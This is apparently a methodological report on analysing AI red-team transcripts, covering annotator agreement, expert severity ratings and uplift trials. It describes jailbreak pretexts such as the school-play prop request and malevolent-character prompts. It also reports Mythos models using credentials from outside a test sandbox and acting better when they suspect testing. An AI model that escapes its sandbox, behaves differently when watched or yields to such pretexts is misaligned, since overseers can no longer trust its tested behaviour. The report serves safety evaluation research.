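NIST's pilot also included a procedure for reducing disagreement. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary needs, or give travel advice. These scenarios stood in for more serious risks. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

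The annotators first judged whether the application had violated its guardrail, the rule about what it could and couldn't disclose. Withholding permitted information also counted as a violation. Amironesei's slides, *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, describe a process of training, labelling, feedback and calibration, followed by a second review for quality. In annotation, calibration generally means that annotators compare judgements and agree on how to apply the rules.

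Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues. Before calibration, NIST counted 185 "yes" judgements on guardrail violation, 445 "no" and 111 "unable to determine". In another 223 cases, the annotator's answer to an earlier question ruled out a decision. These figures add up to 964, the number of risk-assessment annotations, so some dialogues were counted more than once. After calibration, there were 49 "yes" judgements and 218 "no".

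Among the definite answers, the share of violations fell from 29% to 18% after calibration. The second set contains 267 decisions instead of 964, and the totals don't show how much of the fall came from changed judgements and how much from a different selection of cases. They therefore don't establish that calibration exposed 136 false alarms. They also don't show what happened to the "unable to determine" judgements, which made up 15% of the answers to the question before calibration.

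Those uncertain judgements could be valuable to someone building categories. One of NIST's scripted prompts was a question about the series *Friends* that ruled out spoilers after a particular episode of the fourth season. An annotator who has never watched *Friends* may not know whether the answer reveals later plot. Other uncertain cases might involve a behaviour that the rule's author hadn't considered. If calibration removes both kinds from the final count, the analyst loses a hint that the codebook needs another category or the team needs another kind of expertise.

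Zhang and colleagues report better agreement. After revising their codebook, the two coders independently labelled 400 new entries, and Cohen's kappa, a version of the measure for two raters, exceeded 0.67 for every harm category. The gap between 0.55 and 0.67 is weak evidence that people agree more about types of harm than about whether an attack succeeded, because the studies differed in other ways. The Replika coders had helped write the definitions, had met every week to discuss difficult cases, and had the users' comments, which often made clear that something had gone wrong, while Anthropic's reviewers had to decide whether the assistant had said "something bad". Kappa also depends on how common each label is.

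The comparison suggests that after analysts finish revising a codebook, they should test whether coders agree on new material, as Zhang and colleagues did. Agreement on the cases that shaped the definitions would be a weaker test because the coders have already discussed them.

### Testers' scores and annotators' scores

ARIA also collected the testers' own impressions. Greenberg and colleagues published example scores for three applications, from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. In red teaming, the annotators' overall score was higher than the testers' for all three. The table also includes the closest pair of individual questions, one for annotators about guardrail violations and one for testers about successful attacks.

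| Application | Annotators, overall | Testers, overall | Annotators, guardrail violations | Testers, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.52 | 2.24 | 3.87 | 1.98 |
| TV summaries | 3.75 | 3.34 | 5.40 | 3.13 |
| Meal planner | 3.74 | 3.05 | 4.24 | 1.89 |

The overall scores can't show that outside readers notice failures that testers miss, because they combine answers to different questions. The testers' score is the average of two items, the number of successful attacks and how irrelevant the information was. The annotators' score averages eight other items, or nine for the TV application, including guardrail violations but also out-of-date information, unnatural dialogue and information of little value. An annotator who found the dialogue unnatural would therefore have raised the application's risk score. Without unnatural dialogue and low-value information, the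 annotators' score for the TV application would be about 3.4, almost the same as the testers'.

The gap is wider for the two most similar questions, where the annotators' scores are roughly double the testers' in two of the three cases. But the two questions measure different things, even though both answers are on a scale from 0 to 10. Testers reported how many attacks had succeeded, while annotators judged whether a dialogue contained a violation. If the application refused to name the actors, an annotator could mark the refusal as a violation, but a tester trying to extract a spoiler might not count it as a success.

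The samples were also small. The three applications had 51 red teamers in total, and the 196 annotated sessions included scripted tests and trials by ordinary users as well as red teaming. Greenberg and colleagues did not estimate the uncertainty in the scores, and they warn against using them to rank models. In the trials by ordinary users, the order was reversed for the TV application, which users scored at 5.00 and annotators at 3.58. A general tendency of annotators to be stricter therefore doesn't explain the pattern in red teaming.

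In the pilot, NIST decided which questions would count toward the risk score only after testing had finished. It plans to align the annotators' questions with the testers' in future, which would make comparing the two much more informative. NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this kind in September 2026. For this report's purposes, the most useful change would be for the tester and the annotator to both record, for the same reply, whether a violation had occurred and what kind it was.

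### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript seldom shows what the person intended, so an analyst may be unable to distinguish a system that fails under provocation from one that introduces violence into an innocent conversation. Zhang and colleagues describe a popular challenge in which Replika users gave the chatbot imaginary guns or knives to see how it would react. Some reported that it acted out murders or harmed animals. The chatbot's words would be the same whether the user was testing it or sincerely playing a role, but the analyst might want to put the two failures in different categories.

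Exercises can ask testers for the missing information. The draft *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) proposed that red teamers submit their strategy with each attack and that assessors judge both. The pilot's questionnaire asked red teamers whether they had a strategy and how they had adapted it. It also asked how many attacks they had tried, how much effort a violation took, and whether they had seen harmful results outside the scenario. The last question is especially useful for finding new categories, because an annotator checking for spoilers has little reason to label an unrelated harm.

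Ganguli and colleagues ran Anthropic's short descriptions of each planned attack through the preference model and found that they scored as less harmful than the system's replies. This could suggest that fairly mild plans led to worse conversations. However, the researchers caution that the preference model was trained on the assistant's replies and had not seen human-written text in training. The comparison is also uneven because each conversation received the score of its worst reply, while each plan had only one score. The result is therefore weak evidence about the attackers' intentions.

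Anthropic also asked workers how harmful the replies were and how easily someone could act on them. The answers gave no clear signal, and the researchers didn't report them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rate a transcript's severity on a simple scale, but these crowdworkers may not have been qualified to judge. Some had asked for instructions to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they were unsure whether the workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to assess the answers. They suggest bringing in specialist organisations, or letting workers mark the attacks that need an expert to evaluate.

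A tester may also have checked an answer outside the chat, which leaves no trace in the transcript. The pharmacist could have looked up the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen, and a chemist could have compared a quantity with a reference book. The analyst then has to repeat the check. When Anthropic's researchers reviewed replies that seemed to disclose personal information, they found that some of the addresses were invented, but social security and driving licence numbers were harder to verify. A reply with a real number is a privacy violation, and one with an invented number is perhaps closer to misinformation, but an analyst can't tell them apart from the transcript alone.

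Before releasing the dataset, Anthropic removed the conversations flagged by its filter for personal information, to protect people whose details might be real. An outside analyst who builds categories from the public transcripts will therefore probably find fewer privacy cases than the crowdworkers produced. Published transcripts can be missing privacy cases even when they include every failed attack.

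Transcripts omit ideas that testers considered but never tried. Anthropic had trained its models partly on computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs. The crowdworkers may not have thought of asking for them, may have lacked the skill, or may have assumed that such requests fell outside the task. Each explanation would call for a different change to the next exercise, and the transcripts don't show which one is right. During informal testing, Anthropic's staff also found that the model would produce offensive material if they told it to play a malevolent character. None of the nearly 39,000 attempts in the released data uses that type of attack.

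Finally, a transcript may not show why an answer matters, as with the ibuprofen answer. A specialist reading it may supply the missing fact but, unless they were the tester, still has to guess at the intention behind the question. Even the tester can be unsure what happened. NIST's questionnaire asked red teamers how often it was obvious that a violation had occurred, and told those who were unsure to answer "rarely".

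### Using language models to read transcripts

People can't read every transcript closely in a large exercise. Anthropic's reviewers tagged less than 3% of the attacks, so their sample would most likely have missed a category that occurred in one conversation in 5,000. Zhang and colleagues had 35,390 entries, so they coded 2,000 by hand and had OpenAI's GPT-4o code the rest.

The researchers gave the model a definition of each harmful behaviour, along with examples, and asked it to look for harm by the chatbot, not the user. For each entry, the model returned one category, or zero for no harm, and a reason of at most 20 words. On the 2,000 entries that people had already coded, the model's labels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.66. The researchers also checked 30 of the entries the model had placed in each category, where kappa was 0.75.

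The human coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 entries, or 22.7%, but the figure for the full dataset, most of which only the model had read, was 29.3%. The 2,000 entries were a random sample, so a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The model probably applied the definitions more broadly than the people did. A kappa of 0.66 looks respectable, but it doesn't show whether the disagreements tended to go in one direction.

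The check of 30 entries per category also couldn't reveal harms that the model had missed, because it covered only entries the model had labelled harmful. About 25,000 entries had no harm label, so if 2% of them contained a harm, the count would miss 500 cases. An analyst who uses a model to label entries should also read a random sample of those without a harm label, preferably with someone who knows the subject. NIST, by comparison, relied on human judgement for all the ARIA scores that Greenberg and colleagues published.

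A model given a finished codebook is also unlikely to produce new categories. Zhang and colleagues told the model to choose one of 13 behaviours or report no harm, so it had to force an unfamiliar harm into an existing category or discard it. It could assign only one category per entry, so if Replika both insulted a user and pressed them to buy something, the entry could count as verbal abuse or manipulation but not both. An analyst could instead let the model assign several labels, or choose "other" and explain why, then use the explanations to decide which conversations to read in full.

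The Replika entries were short, typically a few exchanges from a screenshot. The record of an AI agent can contain hundreds of steps, such as running programs, opening files and sending messages, and coders who agree on screenshots may not agree on these longer records. Choosing the unit to code is also harder, because a single command may be harmless but cause harm in combination with others far from it in the record. The record may also omit the effects of the agent's actions, such as whether a message it sent led someone to hand over a password.

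When coding such a run, it is safer to have a model flag steps that may be relevant, and then code those steps in the original record, than to code a model's summary. With a summary, the analyst would again be relying on a secondhand account, but one without the professional knowledge that makes a pharmacist's account useful. The analyst still needs to read some runs from beginning to end, because the model can miss a dangerous combination of drugs or commands.

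## Severity: what the expert's rating adds

After finding a harmful answer, an analyst still has to judge its severity, which is how bad the harm would be if it occurred. Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks a model how to take methotrexate, and the model replies, politely and fluently, that the usual dose is 15 milligrams a day. Patients normally take that amount once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. A lay coder would probably pass the answer, while a pharmacist would give it the highest severity rating.

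The answer would score low on other measures that people easily confuse with severity. It wouldn't count as a successful attack, because the patient wasn't attacking the system, and it isn't offensive. A reply that insulted the patient but gave the right schedule would be offensive and do much less harm. Severity also differs from likelihood. The label on the box may say "once a week", and the patient may notice it, which lowers the chance of a death but not its severity.

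A form that asks for a single "risk level", as OpenAI's commonly do, lets testers merge severity and likelihood. Suppose one error has a one in 10,000 chance of killing the user, and another has an even chance of wasting their afternoon. A tester could reasonably enter "medium" for both, and an analyst who saw only that word couldn't tell them apart. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of AI advice on cases that doctors refer to specialists, avoids this with separate questions about how often the advice could cause harm and how severe the harm would be.

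Medicine also has existing scales that measure only severity. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated mistaken recommendations on a World Health Organization scale with five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. "Severe" means an outcome that needs life-saving or other major treatment and involves a shorter life or major lasting harm. The clinicians also wrote a brief reason for each rating.

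### How severity changes the categories

In the ChatGPT exercise, Chang and colleagues put all factual inaccuracies in one category. One user asked whether a woman with chest pain could be having a certain kind of heart attack if her heart tracing lacked the usual sign, and the model said no. A reviewer commented that the sign can take up to 12 hours to appear. Another user asked for examples of people with symptoms like a patient's, and the model gave Serena Williams as a case of asthma. The reviewer could find no record of her having it. The heart attack answer could delay emergency treatment, while the Williams answer would probably just waste a doctor's time. Severity ratings would give an analyst grounds to separate the errors that could kill a patient from the rest.

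Chang and colleagues' "safety" category was a yes-or-no judgement that covered any inaccuracy that would put a patient's health at risk if someone followed the advice. Seventy-one responses met this description, but the count doesn't show how many could have killed someone. The researchers cite an earlier study with a more informative result. Clinicians reviewed GPT-4's draft replies to simulated messages from cancer patients and saw potential for severe harm in 11 of 156 cases and a risk of death in one.

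Severity ratings can also draw attention to a category that an analyst would neglect without them. For the NOHARM test, 29 physicians made 12,747 judgements about whether actions would help or harm the patient. According to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), up to 24.6% of cases had the potential for severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test that the model never mentioned. An analyst who codes transcripts for false or offensive statements would find nothing to label in most of these cases.

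An analyst can record severity separately from the type of harm. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, has seven categories of harm and a separate severity scale from 1 to 5, so an analyst can count the same cases by type or by severity. A language model assigned the severity scores. To check them, the researchers asked two experts only whether each of 100 dialogues was harmful, and counted any model score of 2 or more as harmful. The check therefore couldn't show whether the model confused a 2 with a 5.

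Recording severity separately is the safer starting point, because an analyst can split a category later but can't recover ratings that nobody collected. A split makes sense when the serious cases need their own test or safeguard. For example, checking doses against a drug reference would catch the methotrexate answer but not invented facts about celebrities.

### Whether severity requires specialist knowledge

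The argument for relying on experts' ratings has four premises: judging severity requires knowing an answer's consequences, experts have this knowledge, they rate the same answer consistently, and they explain their ratings in their reports. The evidence for each is uneven.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested lay readers in a situation similar to the methotrexate case. They had GPT-3 answer 150 medical questions from an online health service. Four physicians judged the answers' accuracy, and their combined scores rated 44% as low. Ninety-six members of the public then read a mix of doctors' and AI answers without knowing the source. The readers accepted the low-accuracy AI answers as valid 87% of the time and the doctors' answers 81% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also said they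 were about as likely to follow the inaccurate advice as the doctors'.

GPT-3 is an old model, and "low accuracy" often meant only that most of the physicians had answered "maybe", so many of these answers may not have been dangerous. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, whereas a coder would be looking for mistakes. Even so, the study supports the premise that people without medical training miss fluent errors. It also fits Anthropic's results, in which crowdworkers' ratings of how harmful the replies were gave no clear signal.

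Medical training doesn't make the errors easy to find, either. Chang and colleagues report that inappropriate responses tended to be subtle and took a long time to verify. In some, the model cited real articles that didn't support its claims, so a reviewer had to look up the articles to find the problem. Ahmad and colleagues expect that judging risk will require more knowledge as models become more capable.

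A lay coder who learns that taking methotrexate daily can be fatal can see that an answer recommending it is dangerous without asking a pharmacist. The specialist's contribution may be a fact that others can apply once it is written down. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Non-specialist raters then reached substantial agreement. Their agreement doesn't prove that they were right, and the researchers plan to use specialists as raters in future. Written criteria also cover only the errors their writers anticipated, so they are less useful for discovering new hazards.

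### What specialists know about consequences

A psychiatrist's severity rating of a chatbot's reply is often an informed guess. A pharmacist rating an overdose can look up what happens to people who take methotrexate every day, but psychiatrists have no comparable reference for many chatbot replies. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, interviewed three psychiatrists who had rated AI answers to invented messages about mental health. One pointed out that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Another said that the same reply could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that raters might each imagine a different patient. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance.

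Knowing that an answer came from an AI may also influence the rating. When Shekar and colleagues had six physicians rate unlabeled answers from doctors and AI, the ratings did not differ significantly for accuracy, strength or completeness. Three other physicians, who knew the source, rated the AI answers significantly lower on all three measures. Because the raters were different people, some of the gap could come from differences between the two groups. Red teamers always know that they are rating an AI, and their task is to find fault with it, so their severity ratings may be too high.

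Experience within a profession can also matter. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications*, pharmacy experts and pharmacy interns scored the same material on criteria including potential harm, and their scores differed notably. The six reviewers in Chang and colleagues' exercise were medical students with access to a medical library. When ratings are described as "expert-rated", an analyst should check how senior the experts were and whether they worked in the relevant speciality.

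### How far specialists agree

Jafari and colleagues provide the most detailed test of consistency. The three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models on eight questions, including the severity of potential harm and its likelihood. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which suits numerical scales and estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the answers. In simplified form:

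ICC = V<sub>answers</sub> / (V<sub>answers</sub> + V<sub>raters</sub> + V<sub>rest</sub>)

V<sub>answers</sub> is the variance between answers, V<sub>raters</sub> is the variance due to some raters being generally stricter than others, and V<sub>rest</sub> is the remaining variance. The ICC was 0.19 for severity and 0.16 for likelihood, both poor by the researchers' benchmark, which sets the cutoff at 0.40. Averaging several raters' scores divides V<sub>raters</sub> and V<sub>rest</sub> by the number of raters, which raised the severity ICC to 0.41. By the same formula, reaching 0.75, the benchmark for excellent agreement, would take about 14 such psychiatrists for each finding, more than most red-team exercises could afford.

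The low figures may exaggerate the problem for red teaming. One psychiatrist's severity ratings averaged 4.73 out of 5, and the others' averages were apparently not much more than 0.7 points away, so most of the answers seem to have received similar ratings. The ICC falls when answers vary little, much as kappa falls when one label dominates. Suppose the disagreement terms add up to 0.4. If the variance between answers is 0.1, the ICC is 0.2, but if it is 1.2, the ICC is 0.75, although the raters disagree just as much. The same psychiatrists might therefore have a higher ICC on a set of red-team findings that ranged from trivial to lethal.

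Jafari and colleagues are also inconsistent about the direction of the harm scale. In their methods, they describe 5 as the best score on every question, but in their results they treat it as the most harmful. The psychiatrist's average of 4.73 could therefore mean that the answers seemed nearly harmless or extremely dangerous. This doesn't affect the agreement figures if all three raters used the scale in the same direction, but it weakens the researchers' claim that this psychiatrist was consistently the strictest.

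The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that might support suicidal thoughts than about answers concerning attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their ratings lay 0.60 points from the average in the suicide cases and 0.46 in the ADHD cases. The gap is statistically significant but small, and it was measured across all eight questions, so it doesn't show that severity ratings in particular were less consistent for suicide. Severity and likelihood ratings had a correlation of 0.914, which is more worrying for anyone who wants separate ratings. The psychiatrists seem to have made one overall judgement of risk, even though they rated the two separately.

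Other exercises have found better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated chatbots' handling of suicide risk with a reliability of about 0.77. Their rubric included specific items, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to a human. Clinicians may find it easier to agree on whether a chatbot did something than on how much harm might follow. But the studies also used different conversations and raters, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

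Two studies of ChatGPT's answers about medicines similarly suggest that people can agree that an answer is wrong and still disagree about how dangerous it is. In *Examining Real-World Medication Consultations and Drug-Herb Interactions*, two pharmacists disagreed about whether an answer was appropriate in only 10 of 80 cases, which they settled by consensus, but they weren't rating severity. In *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy*, raters judged answers about 87 medicines, with a kappa of 0.42 for correctness and 0.25 for safety. About four in five answers got the top score on each measure, so an imbalance in the scores probably doesn't explain the lower agreement on safety.

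Published ratings often don't show such disagreements. In Chang and colleagues' exercise, two students reviewed each response and a third broke ties, but the team doesn't report how often the first two differed. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* used the more severe label whenever two clinicians disagreed. This rule is cautious about patient safety, but it inflates the number of severe cases, and the inflation grows as more clinicians rate each item. Analysts comparing two exercises should check how each one settled disagreements before concluding that one model is more dangerous.

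### Expertise from belonging to the affected group

People may also know the consequences of an answer from lived experience, which *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) treated as a form of expertise. For this Google DeepMind exercise, 225 red teamers produced 8,360 dialogues with a chatbot in January 2024. Medical professionals judged the medical dialogues, fact-checkers judged those about public affairs, and members of the targeted group normally judged attacks involving hate speech or stereotypes. Some people from outside the group also judged these attacks, so that the team could see whether membership made a difference.

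Members of the group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%, so the gap could be as small as six points. When each rule was considered separately, the difference was significant only for hate speech, where members found a violation in 50% of cases and outsiders in about 41%. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudice.

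These results concern the recognition of harm, not its severity. The four-point scale ran from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", so it measured raters' confidence. A rater could be certain that a minor insult broke the rule and unsure about a much more damaging answer. The results show that the choice of rater can change which cases an analyst has to work with, and a hazard list based only on outsiders' judgements might have no category for positive stereotypes. They don't show that members were right whenever they disagreed with outsiders.

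Weidinger and colleagues treated disagreement between annotators as information. Each annotator explained their rating, and if two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read both explanations, then gave and explained their own rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. Agreement was moderate, at 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The explanations showed that some disagreements came from the instructions. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a fictional story that contained a stereotype also promoted it. An average of the scores would hide this problem, which an analyst could fix by rewriting the rule.

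### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Suppose two pharmacists rate the methotrexate answer 5 and 2. If the lower rating comes with the note "normal daily dose", the analyst can check a drug reference, see that the pharmacist is wrong, and discount the rating. If the note is "the label will warn the patient", the pharmacist has the pharmacology right but has mixed likelihood into the severity rating. The analyst needs the note to distinguish these cases because the rating is 2 in both.

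A dispute about values calls for a different response. Jafari and colleagues asked the psychiatrists to rate how clearly each answer acknowledged the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In the interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a good answer had to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their ratings differed because they held different standards, not because one of them had misunderstood the scale. No reference book can settle this, and an average of 3 would represent neither view.

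Some findings involve both kinds of dispute. In one of Chang and colleagues' safety cases, a user told the model to act as the doctor of an 89-year-old man who had refused resuscitation. The man's family wanted to reverse his decision and threatened to sue, and the model agreed to suspend the do-not-resuscitate order for the night. Two doctors might disagree about whether the man was capable of making the decision, which is partly a medical question. They might also disagree about whether reviving him against his wishes is worse than letting him die because of a decision he may not have understood. An analyst who knows only that one doctor chose "moderate" and the other "severe" can't tell whether to look for more facts or to define a separate category for overriding a patient's wishes.

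Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would resolve disagreements like the one between the psychiatrists, and they warn that it might only make raters conform. They recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before rating, and keeping ratings from different approaches separate. With three raters, they can't show how common each approach is among psychiatrists, but red teams can still use the advice. If a finding is serious under one approach and minor under another, the analyst can record both ratings and why they differ, and whoever sets the company's policy can choose between them.

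Whether a report passes on the expert's reasons depends on what the form requires. OpenAI's forms commonly leave room for reasons, but outsiders can't check how informative the testers' notes are. Weidinger and colleagues asked for an explanation with every rating and suggested three to five sentences. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists only after they had finished rating, so the interviews explain the psychiatrists' general approach better than they explain any single score. In a useful note on the methotrexate answer, the pharmacist would say that daily use can be fatal, state the assumption that the patient has arthritis and would follow the advice, and cite the drug reference that gives the weekly schedule.

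## Realism: whether the harm could happen outside the test

The pharmacist who rated the methotrexate answer assumed that a patient would follow the advice. That assumption concerns realism, which is how far a real person could and would bring about the harm with what the system gave them. An analyst can assess realism by asking whether the output would work, whether the likely user could act on it, whether it adds anything to other sources, and whether anyone would try.

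Suppose a lawyer testing a model gets it to forge a court order directing a bank to pay an elderly woman's savings to her nephew. The forgery fails if the bank calls the court. Even if the bank doesn't call, the nephew may not know where to send the order or what to say when someone asks for his lawyer's name. He might do just as well by copying a genuine order and changing the details. He also has to be willing to commit a serious crime under his own name. The transcript contains the forged order but few of these facts.

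| Question | What the transcript can show | What the analyst has to learn elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Would it work? | Whether the order is complete and consistent | How banks check court orders |
| Could the likely user act on it? | Whether the lawyer had to correct the draft | What someone without legal training would do with it |
| Does it add anything? | Very little | What the nephew could find or make without the model |
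| Would anyone try? | Very little, because attacking was the lawyer's job | How often relatives commit this kind of fraud |

A transcript is more useful when the analyst can test the output, as with computer code. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) cites a security firm's report that every other leading model the firm tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs this model found. Confirmation shows that the bugs are real, but the firm compared the model with other models, so the result doesn't show whether an attacker with ordinary tools would have found the same bugs.

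Some harms need no attacker. A patient can take methotrexate daily by mistake, so the realism of that harm depends on how often patients ask models about doses. For AI agents, realism depends on how often an agent meets the circumstances of the test. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. These figures don't measure how often the models would escape in ordinary use, where an agent can presumably finish most tasks without leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model behaves better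 when it detects a test, the transcripts will make a hazard look less realistic than it is.

### Uplift and what to compare it with

Uplift can be measured as a ratio, p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>, or a difference, p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>, where p<sub>1</sub> is the share of people who succeed at a harmful task with the system and p<sub>0</sub> is the share who succeed with other available means. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only two successes per hundred people, while a rise from 50% to 70% multiplies the rate by just 1.4 but adds twenty.

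Both measures depend on what the "other available means" include. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic measured uplift against the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. The same answer might add very little compared with last year's models. The newer baseline is useful to a company that wants to know what one more release would change. But if every developer compared its model only with its rivals' latest models, each release could look harmless while the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

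OpenAI's list of areas to test includes some fairly direct questions for experts about uplift. For the natural sciences, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking where a model's abilities "meaningfully alter the risk landscape", and they name speed, accuracy, efficiency, cost effectiveness and the expertise required. The cybersecurity entry lists the same five factors. They are worth separating because a model that saves a forger an hour affects speed, while one that lets the nephew do without a crooked lawyer affects the expertise required, and so increases the number of people who could commit the fraud. None of the five covers whether anyone would try. The entry for law is mostly about the model's limitations, so it wouldn't prompt the lawyer to explain what the forged order adds to what a forger could already do.

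A model can save experts a lot of time on a plan that scores poorly for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in Anthropic's system card for those models. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, and most participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These participants would probably have given the model a high rating on a form that asked only how much it had helped.

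### Expert forecasts and a laboratory trial

Biology offers a rare chance to compare experts' expectations with a measured result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their safety classifiers. The virus is naturally unable to replicate, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

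Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, one or two people could have reversed the order, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have hindered people or helped them substantially, but a fivefold gain is very unlikely. People with AI models tended to get further through the tasks even when they didn't finish.

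Novices gained much more from models in a test done entirely on computers than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 and raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies had different tasks and participants, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the difference between knowing how to do the work and doing it. The models helped less in the laboratory partly because they often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks. Participants who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the correct materials about as often as everyone else. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

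An expert red teamer would have noticed many of those mistakes and asked the model to correct them, so the transcript might contain a workable procedure that a novice would never have obtained. Anyone judging whether the likely user could act on an answer should therefore check how much of it depended on the tester's corrections and well-chosen questions.

The trial's organisers also arranged forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many novices would complete the core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts, and its last column shows the second figure divided by the first.

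| | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but their medians imply the smallest relative uplift, 1.3, which is close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks after pooling their data. The virologists seem to have mainly misjudged what novices can do in a laboratory, with or without AI, which makes sense for people who learned these skills long ago. The evidence is thin because a ratio of two medians isn't anyone's actual forecast, the groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

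These results give some reason to distrust specialists' estimates of what lay people can accomplish. They don't show that red teamers' realism ratings are generally too high, because the forecasters predicted the outcome of a trial and didn't read a transcript or judge a particular answer. No study seems to have tested red teamers' ratings of individual findings in a laboratory.

The trial is also too old to measure what current systems can do, and no laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. After learning the results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

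Written tests do show progress. In a trial for the Mythos Preview card, biologists with PhDs wrote protocols for a difficult virology procedure that had already been published, and graders checked them for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that the procedure is hard to carry out even with a perfect protocol.

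No such trial can answer whether anyone would try, because the organisers pay the participants to do so. Let N<sub>0</sub> be the number of people who would attempt a crime without the system and N<sub>1</sub> the number who would attempt it with the system. Then:

extra successes = N<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> − N<sub>0</sub>p<sub>0</sub>

Suppose that without a model, 200 people a year would try to forge a court order and 2% would succeed, producing four forgeries. If a model raised the success rate to 3%, there would be six. If it also made forgery look so easy that 400 people tried, there would be 12. A trial measures the two success rates but not the increase in attempts, which accounts for six of the eight additional forgeries in this example.

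The forecasters apparently considered skill only one of several obstacles. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk.

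### Hazards that look too odd to be real

An expert can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real hazard. Suppose the model refuses to forge a court order until the lawyer asks for one as a prop for a school play, with a case number and a judge's signature. The lawyer might leave this out of the report, believing that no fraudster would think of it. The analyst would then have no case to form a category from.

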